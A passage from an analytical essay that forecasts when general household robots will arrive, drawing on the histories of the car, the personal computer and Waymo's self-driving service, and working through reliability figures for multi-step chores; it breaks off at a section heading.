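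Physical Intelligence has also tried harder chores, which the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed as a challenge to robot makers. The company used a model called π0.6, as eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* describes. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate at about 52% after extra training for each task, usually with less than nine hours of data.

Their own review, published in February 2026, is the best independent overview. For each of six household tasks, they looked for the most capable robot of any shape and rated it on a five-level scale: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment, and production deployment.

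| Household task | Rating | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Commercial use on the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Reliable success on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in the lab | One robot that does dishes, storage and surfaces |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in the lab | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
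| Water plants | Significant limits in the lab | Careful pouring, and plants or rooms new to the robot |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | A complete pasta dish or salad |

No task had reached even the pilot level. The ratings can go out of date quickly, and only two months later π0.7 replaced the bag in a trash can. But Rivière and Denain's main finding is about transfer, which this field also calls generalisation. They found good evidence that a robot could cope with new homes and objects for only two tasks, laundry and tidying. Even for those, nobody had tested some ordinary variations, such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto a plate.

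They were less worried about speed. The robots were typically two to ten times slower than people, but an owner who is out all day may not care whether folding takes five minutes or thirty. They estimated that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could find a large consumer market at around $20,000.

Robots do work unaided for customers when the job is narrower. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the results were acceptable. Amazon and other companies use robots to pick and move goods in warehouses, and roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put their reliability above 99%. These machines work by any reasonable definition, but they depend on uniform towels or on a building arranged to suit the robot, and households have neither.

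### NEO and its operators

NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid from 1X, is the home robot that people can order. According to Fortune (2025), 1X opened orders in late October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months, and called NEO the first consumer-ready humanoid. If NEO works as promised, there is a strong case for counting it as the robot equivalent of Benz's car.

Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO at 1X's headquarters before the launch. The robot did not complete a single task on its own, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it throughout. Touretzky (2025), in *first humanoid home robot*, a message to a mailing list for AI researchers, praised Stern's video for its account of the robot's limits and of the privacy and safety problems.

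Press accounts of what appears to be the same test give timings. Notebookcheck reports that the robot took 67 seconds to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator and hand it to someone a few steps away, mostly because it struggled with the refrigerator door. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the robot took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing and almost fell over while closing the dishwasher.

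This was almost exactly Wang's errand with the bottle of water, and a human did all the understanding, so the result is no evidence about NEO's AI. It shows that the body and the remote controls were slow and a little unsteady in October 2025. However, Notebookcheck adds that the robot was a predecessor of the model 1X intended to ship, which was supposed to be more dexterous and autonomous.

According to SMARTmania, NEO is meant to work by itself by default, using an AI model called Redwood, but the first owners will receive a robot that can do only basic tasks alone. 1X has initially disabled cooking. For a job the robot doesn't know, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States operates it remotely, and the company uses these sessions to train the model. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example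 of what NEO can do unaided, and suggests that any task longer than about 30 seconds is probably too much for it. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, promised that NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well at first, according to SlashGear.

That promise had still not been met late in the year. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, wrote in July that the robot would initially rely on operators and would reach American homes at the end of 2026. OODA Loop's *1X NEO* gives the same date for the first private customers. SMARTmania reports that a factory in California is already making the robots and that customers elsewhere will wait until at least 2027. On 25 October 2026 Компьютерра (2026), in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, announced that humanoids had finally come to people's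 apartments, but that an operator in a headset controls NEO. A robot can be on sale without yet working in a customer's home, and a test of the shipped robot with the operator disconnected would be far more informative than any of these announcements.

Like 1X, Wang's own company, Unitree, relies on operators. It tells customers that most tasks will need teleoperation while the robots learn, according to BGR. The Robot Report published an argument that 1X should embrace teleoperation and sell NEO as a way for people to do housework from miles away. NEO might then count as a first working machine, but only as a remote-controlled one that needs a paid worker for anything difficult.

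### Adding the car's lag

The Curved Dash Oldsmobile appeared 15 years after Benz applied for his patent, and Ford's moving assembly line appeared 27 years after. Adding these lags to the date of each candidate for the first working robot gives the following dates for mass production.

| Starting point | Year | 15 years later | 27 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unimate | 1961 | 1976 | 1988 |
| Shakey | about 1970 | 1985 | 1997 |
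| ASIMO | 2000 | 2015 | 2027 |
| SayCan | 2022 | 2037 | 2049 |
| NEO, if it proves useful without an operator | 2026 | 2041 | 2053 |
| A robot that passes Wang's test on his slowest estimate | 2036 | 2051 | 2063 |

The forecast depends much more on which robot counts as the first working one than on which milestone is used from the car's history. Starting from SayCan instead of Unimate adds 61 years, while using the assembly line instead of the Oldsmobile adds only 12.

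The first range failed, because nobody was mass-producing a general-purpose robot by 1988 or for decades afterwards. But industrial arms were common in car factories by then, so the same range would look quite good as a forecast of factory arms alone. The lag itself may have been reasonable. The mistake was to expect machines that repeat one motion to develop into machines that do whatever their owner asks.

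Shakey's range also failed, which is harder to excuse because Shakey did follow requests. Nobody had shown that its method would work in a room that hadn't been prepared for it, though a forecaster in 1970 could have argued that Shakey needed only better cameras, arms and computers to become a household robot. Most of today's demonstrations don't show that a robot can work in an unprepared room either, which is a good reason to give tests in unfamiliar homes more weight than impressive laboratory feats.

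If ASIMO counts as the first working robot, the forecast range has one year left. Companies already ship humanoids by the tens of thousands, so somebody could plausibly declare this forecast correct in 2027. It would be correct about walking robots with arms, but most of them can't do housework.

Of the ranges that start from a past robot, only SayCan's, 2037 to 2049, has neither failed nor nearly run out. But if SayCan corresponds to Benz's stationary engine of 1879, the car's lag should start from that engine too. The Oldsmobile came 22 years after the engine and the assembly line 34 years after, which moves the forecast to 2044 to 2056. Starting robots from a laboratory prototype and the car from a complete vehicle makes the forecast dates about seven years too early.

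### If no robot has qualified yet

No robot has yet been shown to meet the definition for varied housework on request. Physical Intelligence's robots work on their own in unfamiliar rooms, but only in experiments where researchers choose the tasks. NEO has customers, but it depends on an operator for most of what they would want it to do. DYNA's machines work autonomously for customers, but they only handle towels.

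This standard is arguably stricter than the one Benz's car had to meet. The car had less than one horsepower, and Bertha Benz had to make repairs on the road to Pforzheim. By the car's standard, an early NEO that its owner used every day to carry laundry and clear the table, with no one in a headset controlling it, would probably count as a working robot, even if it failed Wang's test badly.

Unreliability is a bigger problem in a robot than in a car, though the objection has some force. A car that broke down after ten kilometres had still carried its passengers that far. A robot that leaves half the dishes on the counter has also saved some work, but one that breaks a glass on the kitchen floor has created more work than it saved. A robot therefore probably needs a fairly high success rate to be useful at all, though the 80% threshold is only Wang's guess.

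The effect of the stricter standard on the forecast depends on how long robots take to get from the first level to the second, which could be two years or ten.

The lag taken from the car's history starts only once a working machine exists, so a forecaster who thinks no robot qualifies yet must first use other evidence to predict when one will. The uncertainty of that prediction then carries into the final date. Until a working robot appears, the lag gives only an earliest possible date. If none has appeared by the end of 2026, the car's lag of 15 to 27 years puts that date at 2042, and each further year without one makes it a year later.

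## The personal computer: forecasts by Moravec and Gates

The personal computer began as a kit for hobbyists in 1975, and by 2000 about half of American homes had one. Roboticists have long hoped that robots would spread in a similar way. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful within a decade. He thought robots could then move and sense like reptiles, and do with physical objects what personal computers do with data. He later published a timetable. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, compared the robotics and personal computer industries in 2007. Enough years have passed to check much of what they expected.

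### Moravec's timetable

Moravec thought that robots were clumsy because their computers were too slow. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999) he estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a brain, starting from the retina at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for one such detection, which gives

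1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's image-processing circuits, so Moravec calculated that a computer would need 75 million MIPS to match it, which he rounded to 100 million. This assumes that every gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called this extrapolation risky.

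He then used animals with smaller brains to mark the stages on the way. The table compares the 1999 figures with those in the updated 2008 article, *Rise of the Robots*, in Scientific American.

| Comparable animal | MIPS, 1999 | MIPS, 2008 | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guppy | 1,000 | 10,000 | Find its way reliably through unfamiliar places |
| Lizard | 5,000 | 20,000 | Run a program for almost any simple chore |
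| Mouse | 100,000 | 100,000 | Adapt to its surroundings and learn from experience |
| Monkey | 5 million | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulation and learn by imitation |
| Human | 100 million | 100 million | Reason and generalise |

Both versions gave 2010 for the lizard-like robot and 2040 for the human-like one. The 2010 robot would be as big as a person and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By 2008, two years before that robot was due, Moravec had quadrupled his estimate of the computing power it needed but had not changed the date. He had been more cautious in *Robots*, a talk from the early 2000s. There he expected that a vacuum cleaner that mapped the home would arrive in 2010, robots with arms that could do several tasks in 2015, and robots that could do most simple chores in 2020.

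Computing power grew on the schedule Moravec forecast. Scientific American reported in 2008 that a few high-end desktop computers had reached 50,000 MIPS, more than he thought a robot needed to match a lizard. By the early 2020s, the best graphics cards for home computers could do roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is about his figure for a human brain, though one of these operations isn't quite the same as one of the instructions he counted.

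Of the four chores on his list, only vacuuming was an ordinary job for a home robot by 2010. Taking out the trash was still at the stage of "significant limits in the lab" when Rivière and Denain rated household robots in 2026.

Moravec had said he would be shown to be wrong if some animal or human skill stayed out of reach even after robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain. The present situation looks a lot like that, but it doesn't settle the matter, because programmers have had cheap computing on that scale for only a few years and most robots carry much less.

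### Gates's missing ingredient

Gates (2007), in *A Robot in Every Home*, compared robotics to computing in the mid-1970s, when he and Paul Allen founded Microsoft. He likened industrial robots to mainframes, the big, expensive computers that companies used for office work. Hobbyists were experimenting with Lego robots as they had once experimented with computer kits. There were no common standards, so anyone building a new robot usually had to start from scratch.

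Hardware was getting cheaper. A megahertz of processing power cost more than $7,000 in 1970 but only pennies when Gates wrote, and the price of a laser range finder had fallen from about $10,000 to $2,000 in a few years. Gates quoted a colleague as saying that the hardware was mostly ready and the software was the problem.

He believed Microsoft had solved the same problem before. Its version of BASIC, a simple programming language, let people run a program written for one computer on another. Microsoft Robotics Studio was supposed to do the same for robots. It included a simulator and a way to handle many sensors at once, so that a robot at the top of a staircase would not keep rolling while its program worked through old readings.

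Gates gave no date and wrote that nobody could be certain the industry would ever take off, but dates can be inferred from his analogy. In an interview a year later, Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008), he recalled that personal computers were not really in the mainstream between 1975 and 1981. If robots in 2007 were where computers had been in 1975, they should have left the hobby stage by 2013 and reach half of American homes by 2032. He warned in the same interview that robots might not follow the same curve, and that cleaning an apartment was "really a tough problem".

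In December 2015 Juniper Research's *Robots to Reside in more than 1 in 10 American Households* (2015) quoted an analyst who compared consumer robotics to the personal computer in the late 1970s. If this comparison and Gates's earlier one were both right, robotics had taken almost nine years to make the progress that personal computing made in perhaps three or four. Nine years after 1975, the IBM PC and the Apple Macintosh were both on sale.

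Much of what Gates had asked for appeared. Microsoft released Kinect, a mass-produced depth camera for its games console, and Scientific American's *A Robot in Every Home?* describes a standard robot platform built around it, meant to let almost anyone build a robot. Many laboratories adopted the Robot Operating System, which is free, shared software. These tools saved researchers a lot of work, but they didn't produce a robot that could tidy a room.

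Gates was right about what people would buy, however. He expected most robots to be specialised devices that looked nothing like people.

### The robot that people bought

In 2008 Moravec described the Roomba, on sale since 2002, as a simple $200 machine that moved at random, sensed only the obstacles next to it and could get trapped in clutter. He had expected a vacuum cleaner to open the mass market, but one that cost about $1,000 and mapped the house.

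iRobot had revenue of $189 million in 2006, including sales of military robots. It has since sold more than 30 million robots, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *iRobot Corporation*.

Even so, the robot vacuum has spread more slowly than the personal computer. YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners* surveyed 1,070 American adults in May 2025 and found that 15% owned a robot vacuum, 23 years after the Roomba's launch. The personal computer was in about half of homes after 25 years, although it cost far more. Most households evidently don't feel they need a cheap robot that does one chore.

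Moravec also expected vacuum cleaners to lead to cleaning robots with arms, and then to robots for general housework. So far, companies have mostly added robots that do other single chores. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) counts 32.72 million cleaning robots shipped in 2025, up 20.1% from 2024, and identifies lawn mowers and window cleaners as the main sources of growth. Companies sell very few robots that help people more directly. In 2024 manufacturers sold about 20.1 million consumer robots, but the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists only 536 for care at home.

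### Market forecasts that have come due

Juniper Research predicted in 2015 that 13% of American households would own a consumer robot by 2020, up from fewer than one in 25 (Crowe, 2015, *13% of US Households to Own Consumer Robots by 2020*). The forecast was very good. After the CES 2021 trade show, Interpret's *Robot vacuum cleaners are still mostly for the early adopter tech crowd* reported that 14% of American consumers owned a robot vacuum.

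Juniper's forecast was also about simple household robots, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and a garden sprinkler. Juniper thought that more complex robots, such as Pepper, needed much better AI. Siegel (2015), in *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*, rightly asked what the robots would do, since someone who read only the headline could have expected a robot that did general housework.

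The market may also have been closer to the 13% target than Juniper thought. Parks Associates (2015) found robot vacuums in 11% of broadband households with incomes above $100,000, nearly double the national average. That implies a national average of about 6%, so American households may already have been almost halfway to the target.

Juniper did much worse on sales. Juniper Research's *Robot Housekeepers to Reside in More Than 1 in 10 American Households* (2017) repeated the household forecast and added that worldwide shipments would rise from 15.7 million in 2017 to 48 million in 2020, or 45% a year. The International Federation of Robotics' *Service robots hit double digit growth worldwide* puts 2020 sales of robots for domestic tasks at almost 18.5 million, up 6% on 2019. The federation works from a sample of manufacturers and may have missed some, but probably not enough to explain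 a forecast 2.6 times too high.

Gates had quoted some bolder hopes. A South Korean ministry wanted a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen. The Japanese Robot Association expected personal robots to be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025, up from about $5 billion. Steady growth towards that figure would have brought the market to about $27 billion in 2020, but ABI Research's *Pandemic Lockdowns Boost Consumer Robotics Market to US$10 Billion in 2020 Revenues* gives $10.4 billion. The Consumer Technology Association's *Consumers Want Robotics That Do Household Chores* includes a later projection of only $12.6 billion for household robots in 2025. These figures cover different categories of robot, but the differences are too small to explain the shortfall.

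ABI Research, a market research firm, also predicted that nearly 79 million homes worldwide would have a robot by 2024, according to EHS Today's *Researchers Say 79 Million Homes to Have Robots by 2024*. This may well have come true. Figures from the International Federation of Robotics suggest sales of about 19 million domestic robots a year between 2020 and 2024. Four years of sales at that rate would put 76 million in use if none broke and each went to a different home. This is only a rough check, because the federation strongly discourages comparing figures from different yearly reports.

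In another forecast, ABI Research's *Homecare Robotics and APAC Push Consumer Robotics Market to 100 Million shipments* (2018) predicted that 100 million consumer robots would ship in 2026, 47.1% of them toys and entertainment robots. The other 53 million would have to come mostly from cleaning robots, but shipments of those will reach only about 39 million in 2026 if they grow as fast as they did in 2025.

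The forecasts that did well were about products already on sale, which chore robots with arms were not. A guest post in IEEE Spectrum, written when Google was buying robotics companies, suggested that people might be able to buy such robots before the end of the 2010s if a rich company invested enough. The decade ended without one on the market. The post's forecast of the business model was closer. It predicted that people would rent a robot for $200 to $500 a month, with call-centre staff able to take control when it got stuck. 1X now offers NEO for $499 a month, with remote operators.

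### Why cheap hardware was not enough

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. A child can pick up a cup from a cluttered table but can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head. For a computer, multiplying the numbers is trivial and picking up the cup is very difficult.

Moravec explained this by how brains evolved. Animals have competed for hundreds of millions of years to find food and avoid danger, so human brains have enormous, highly refined systems for seeing and moving. Arithmetic had little to do with survival. People use tens of billions of neurons to work through about one digit a second, while a computer does arithmetic with as few circuits as possible. A brain rewired into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would be a million times faster than an early computer.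 Early computers seemed powerful because people compared them with humans at arithmetic, which humans do badly.

People's own sense of effort is therefore a poor guide to what will be hard for a robot. Moravec also concluded that robots mainly needed faster computers. He wrote that his approach required no great theories or insights, because steady engineering could do what evolution had done in small steps.

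This is probably where Moravec's forecast went wrong. A faster computer runs a program sooner, but somebody still has to supply the program. Programmers can write bookkeeping software because accountants can state the rules, but nobody can write down complete rules for recognising and gripping any cup in any kitchen. Moravec's estimate covered the computing a brain does each second but left out the evolution and childhood learning that made the brain able to do it. BASIC was so useful because its users could usually describe the steps they wanted, and a shared robot language has much less effect when nobody can describe those steps.

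The Roomba avoids most of this difficulty. It doesn't have to grip anything or recognise much, and if it misses a patch of floor today, it may clean that patch tomorrow.

Personal computers were also useful while still quite limited. Someone who only wanted to play games or write letters had a reason to buy one, and those sales paid for better machines. The guest post in IEEE Spectrum argued that a chore robot would have to save its owner about 40 hours a month to create a large market, and that without a large market nobody could sell it cheaply enough. Failures are also more serious in robots. Moravec reported that customers rejected industrial robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got lost, fell down stairs or rolled over someone's foot. Those customers wanted six months without trouble, while early computer owners put up with much less reliable machines.

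### Starting the clock again

Gates may have been right about what robots lacked but wrong about when it would arrive. If learned models are the missing software, robotics only recently reached the stage personal computers were at in 1975. If robots follow the computer's timeline starting from SayCan in 2022, the hobby stage would end in 2028 and half of American homes would have a robot by 2047. Starting from Physical Intelligence's tests in unfamiliar homes in 2025 moves those dates to 2031 and 2050. Moravec would also be partly right, because training such models takes enormous amounts of computing power, which he expected to become cheap.

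One reason to be careful with these dates is that an owner can't build much on an instruction that may not work. BASIC ran the same program the same way every time, whereas Physical Intelligence's newest model still often fails at new tasks.

The other problem is that a forecaster can always choose a later starting date for the analogy. In 2007, Gates more or less said that the missing software had just arrived. A forecaster who uses the analogy again should therefore say in advance what would count against it. One reasonable test is whether, by 2031, ordinary owners can get a robot to do a chore its makers never trained it on, without help from an engineer or a remote operator. If they still can't, learned models were probably not the equivalent of BASIC, and the dates of 2047 and 2050 lose their basis.

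## The self-driving car: from demonstration to paid service

Self-driving cars are a closer match for household robots than personal computers are, because they have to move safely among people and cope with surroundings that their makers can't fully predict. They took between 8 and 33 years to go from an impressive demonstration to useful work, depending on which demonstration is the starting point. Benz's car had already completed this stage when its lag began.

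### From a Munich motorway to a paying passenger

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University Munich, had a van steer itself along an empty stretch of motorway, using cameras to find the lane. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, saw a talk about it that year. He recalls in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that the idea that self-driving cars might be practical caught on only with the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Driverless cars had to cover about 60 miles of streets on a disused air base, obeying traffic rules among other moving cars. Six of the eleven finalists finished.

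Google began its own project in 2009. By October 2010 its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with a person ready to take over. Brooks rode in one on a California freeway in 2012. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. In October 2020 Waymo began offering the general public paid rides with nobody at the wheel in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. It had given a small group of testers driverless rides since 2019, so driverless service arguably began a year earlier.

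| Milestone | Year | Years after Dickmanns's van | Years after the Urban Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van steers itself on an empty motorway | 1987 | 0 | – |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | 2007 | 20 | 0 |
| Google starts its project | 2009 | 22 | 2 |
| Brooks's freeway ride | 2012 | 25 | 5 |
| Paid driverless rides open to the public | 2020 | 33 | 13 |
| About 4,500 Waymo vehicles in service | 2026 | 39 | 19 |

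The Urban Challenge is a better starting point than the van, which only had to follow a road. But none of the demonstrations before 2019 counts as a first working machine, because none did the job for a user without an engineer present. By that definition, the lag between the first working self-driving car and mass production began around 2020 and has not yet ended.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Ford made more than twice as many Model Ts in that car's first financial year. Most of Waymo's vehicles are in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown from September that lists more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens each in San Antonio and Denver.

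Ridership grew quickly once the service worked. *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News) reports that Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, by which time it operated in 15 markets. Waymo announced the half-million figure in late March 2026, which implies that ridership doubled about every six to seven months. Growth has since slowed. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 4.08 million rides in California in the third quarter, 3% fewer than in the second, although September was the busiest month so far.

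People still help the cars. When the software can't resolve a situation, it requests advice from a remote worker, which it can accept or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty at a time in February, when the company had 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43. Only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). By contrast, each NEO robot needs its own operator whenever it does a job it hasn't learned.

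Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California's third-quarter figures, about one for every 200 miles. That is four stops per 100 rides, but nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger. If stops were as frequent per mile with a passenger as without, an average ride of 4.25 miles would have about a 2% chance of a stop.

Brooks thinks this falls short of what companies promised. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts three groups of human helpers: customer-service agents, the remote workers, and gig workers who do things like shut a door that a passenger left open. His objection to the word "driverless" is fair, but a company can still run thousands of cars if they need help this rarely.

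Freeways have been a bigger problem. Waymo stopped using them in May 2026 after several safety incidents and resumed at the end of July. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November, and that the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. That suspension came nearly 40 years after Dickmanns's van drove itself on a motorway.

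### Forecasts that were too early

Several people who knew the technology well, and had reasons to promote it, expected much faster progress.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in one area in 2020 |
| Ford | 2016 | Cars without steering wheels would work for ride services in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving venture in 2022 |
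| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| General Motors | 2017 | It would run driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary began charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM dropped the business in 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service in 2020 |

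Brin's forecast was the best of these, since it was only about three years late, but the service that opened in 2020 covered a small part of one metropolitan area.

Waymo's recent targets also look too early. Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In November a spokesperson still put the number at over half a million, and FutureSearch, which publishes machine-generated forecasts, rated the target highly improbable. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report from unnamed sources that Waymo wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. To reach that, it would have had to add about 3,500 in the last six weeks of the year.

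Brooks, who made his forecasts in January 2018, has done better. He wrote that driverless taxis would not serve ten major American cities before 2025, or 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. The first forecast held, and the second almost certainly will. But both gave the earliest possible date, and such forecasts are easy to get right by choosing a distant year. He also gave 2032 as the earliest date for a driverless taxi service that lets riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points freely, even in a restricted part of one city. Waymo arguably achieved this years ahead of that date. Brooks still considers the forecast open, and he reports that a Waymo recently left him somewhere other than his house, despite more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

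### Why the last part took longest

The faults that remain in a good self-driving car mostly appear in rare situations. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo vehicles drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The fleet was driving perhaps five million miles a week, so roughly one such incident occurred for every three million miles on all roads. At that rate, Google's engineers could easily have driven their first 140,000 miles without discovering the fault.

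Waymo issued another recall over how its cars handle police hand signals. One car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer, and a collision followed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Fixing a known fault can also take more than one attempt. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations under investigation came after that update.

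Even a safe car needs an enormous number of miles to prove it. If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is about e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one, a company therefore needs

n = 3 ÷ r miles without a death.

Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. More than two years after its public launch, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its safety analysis covered 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and 270 million by the end of June.

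Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Over the 270 million miles, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, but Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review. Quartz also reports that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped, so the record is strong evidence about those roads but much weaker evidence about others.

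Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each added nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. To observe 100 failures, engineers need about 1,000 attempts at 90% reliability but 100,000 at 99.9%. They also tend to fix the common faults first, so those that remain are unusual and mostly unrelated. Engineers can find these faults faster with a bigger fleet, and Waymo now drives far more in a week than Google's self-driving project did in its first two years.

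Extra nines of reliability matter for housework because a chore has many steps. Suppose a robot empties a dishwasher in 20 steps, one for each item, and the chore fails if any step fails. If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, the chance of completing the chore is p²⁰.

| Success per step | Success for the 20-step chore |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98.9% | 80% |
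| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

A robot that fails one step in a hundred therefore fails almost one chore in five. Wang's 80% requires about 98.9% success per step, and 99% requires about 99.95%. To get from the first level to the second, the robot has to cut its failures per step by a factor of about 22. An owner who runs the dishwasher daily would then have about four spoiled chores a year instead of 73.

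The calculation underestimates a robot that can correct its own mistakes. If the robot always notices a failed step and gets one more try with the same chance of success, 90% per step becomes 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and the chore succeeds 82% of the time instead of 12%. If it notices only 80% of its failures, the chore succeeds about 57% of the time. Noticing mistakes may therefore help as much as making fewer of them. These figures assume that the robot can try the step again, which is possible after dropping a towel but not after breaking a glass.

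### Are homes harder than roads?

The robotics researcher Matthias Plappert argued in 2026 that general home robots are like self-driving cars, but harder. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* makes the same comparison, because homes vary much more than highways. Roads have lanes, signs and rules that most drivers follow, but people can leave all sorts of objects on a kitchen counter. Brooks adds that a humanoid meant to take over any manual job must handle objects as well as a person does, just as people expect a robotaxi to drive as well as a person in a city.

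Most robot mistakes, such as dropping a plate, are less serious than a car crash, and people who expect faster progress can point to this. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 190,000 joules of kinetic energy, while a 30 kg humanoid, which is light for its height, releases about 240 joules if it topples from standing. That is about 800 times less, but it equals the energy of a 10 kg weight dropped from 2.4 metres, which could badly injure a toddler.

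Stairs make this worse for robots with legs. A car in trouble can usually brake and stop, but a two-legged robot that cuts its motors halfway up a staircase falls. A wheeled robot avoids the problem by staying on one floor, which makes it less useful.

A home robot can make some of its worst mistakes without using any force. Corso (2026), in *Beyond the CES hype*, lists a burner left on, a missed pill and a fall in the shower, and concludes that home robots must work safely 99.999% of the time. He doesn't derive that figure, and it is surely far too strict for folding towels, though it may be about right for using a stove. Because the required reliability depends on the task, a company can start with harmless tasks, as 1X did when it disabled cooking on NEO. Waymo did something similar by starting in the suburbs of Phoenix.

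That makes a limited home robot much easier to sell than a general one. Its maker would still need to prove it safe, because even a robot that only folds towels can fall on a child. To show with 95% confidence that its robots cause less than one serious injury per 10,000 robot-years, a company would need 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury. It could collect those in a year with 30,000 robots, but it would have to put them in people's homes before it had the proof.

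Another reply is that a robot can stop and ask for help. Waymo's service is good evidence for this, since one remote worker can support dozens of cars. Asking should be even easier at home, where the owner may be in the next room and a robot stopped in the hallway doesn't hold up traffic. Asking the owner would also avoid letting a remote worker see into the house.

But the robot has to recognise that it needs help. The Waymo vehicles in the closed lanes kept driving, and a kitchen robot might similarly put a plastic bowl on a hot burner without asking. The answer it gets can also be wrong. All the companies in a Senate inquiry claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers, but Senator Markey's office notes that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this. And when a child runs under a robot carrying a pan of boiling water, nobody has time to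 answer a question. Asking works well when the robot can safely wait for an answer, which is probably true of most problems with laundry but very few of the dangers near a stove.

The strongest reason to expect robots to reach paid service faster than self-driving cars did is that machine perception is far better than it was in 2009, when Google started its self-driving project. By Brooks's account, neural networks overtook older methods of labelling images only in 2012. Google must have spent some of the 11 years between starting the project and launching to the public on work that a robot company can now skip. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), vision-language-action models can also handle some behaviour that engineers once had to program by hand.

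Better perception doesn't solve everything, though. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, told Quanta that robots must "master physics" to work like humans. Unlike a car, which mostly has to avoid touching things, a household robot has to touch them constantly. It needs enough force to open a stiff drawer but not enough to crush a paper cup, and a camera shows little of that force. Even on the road, good perception is not always enough, as the closed freeway lanes show. Better perception should help a robot keep its distance from children, provided that its own arm or the laundry basket it is carrying doesn't block the view.

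On balance, Plappert's comparison holds for a robot that does everything in the house, including using the stove and climbing the stairs. It is much less convincing for a robot that only tidies, carries and folds, stays on one floor, and can leave a job unfinished.

### Adding the self-driving car's lag

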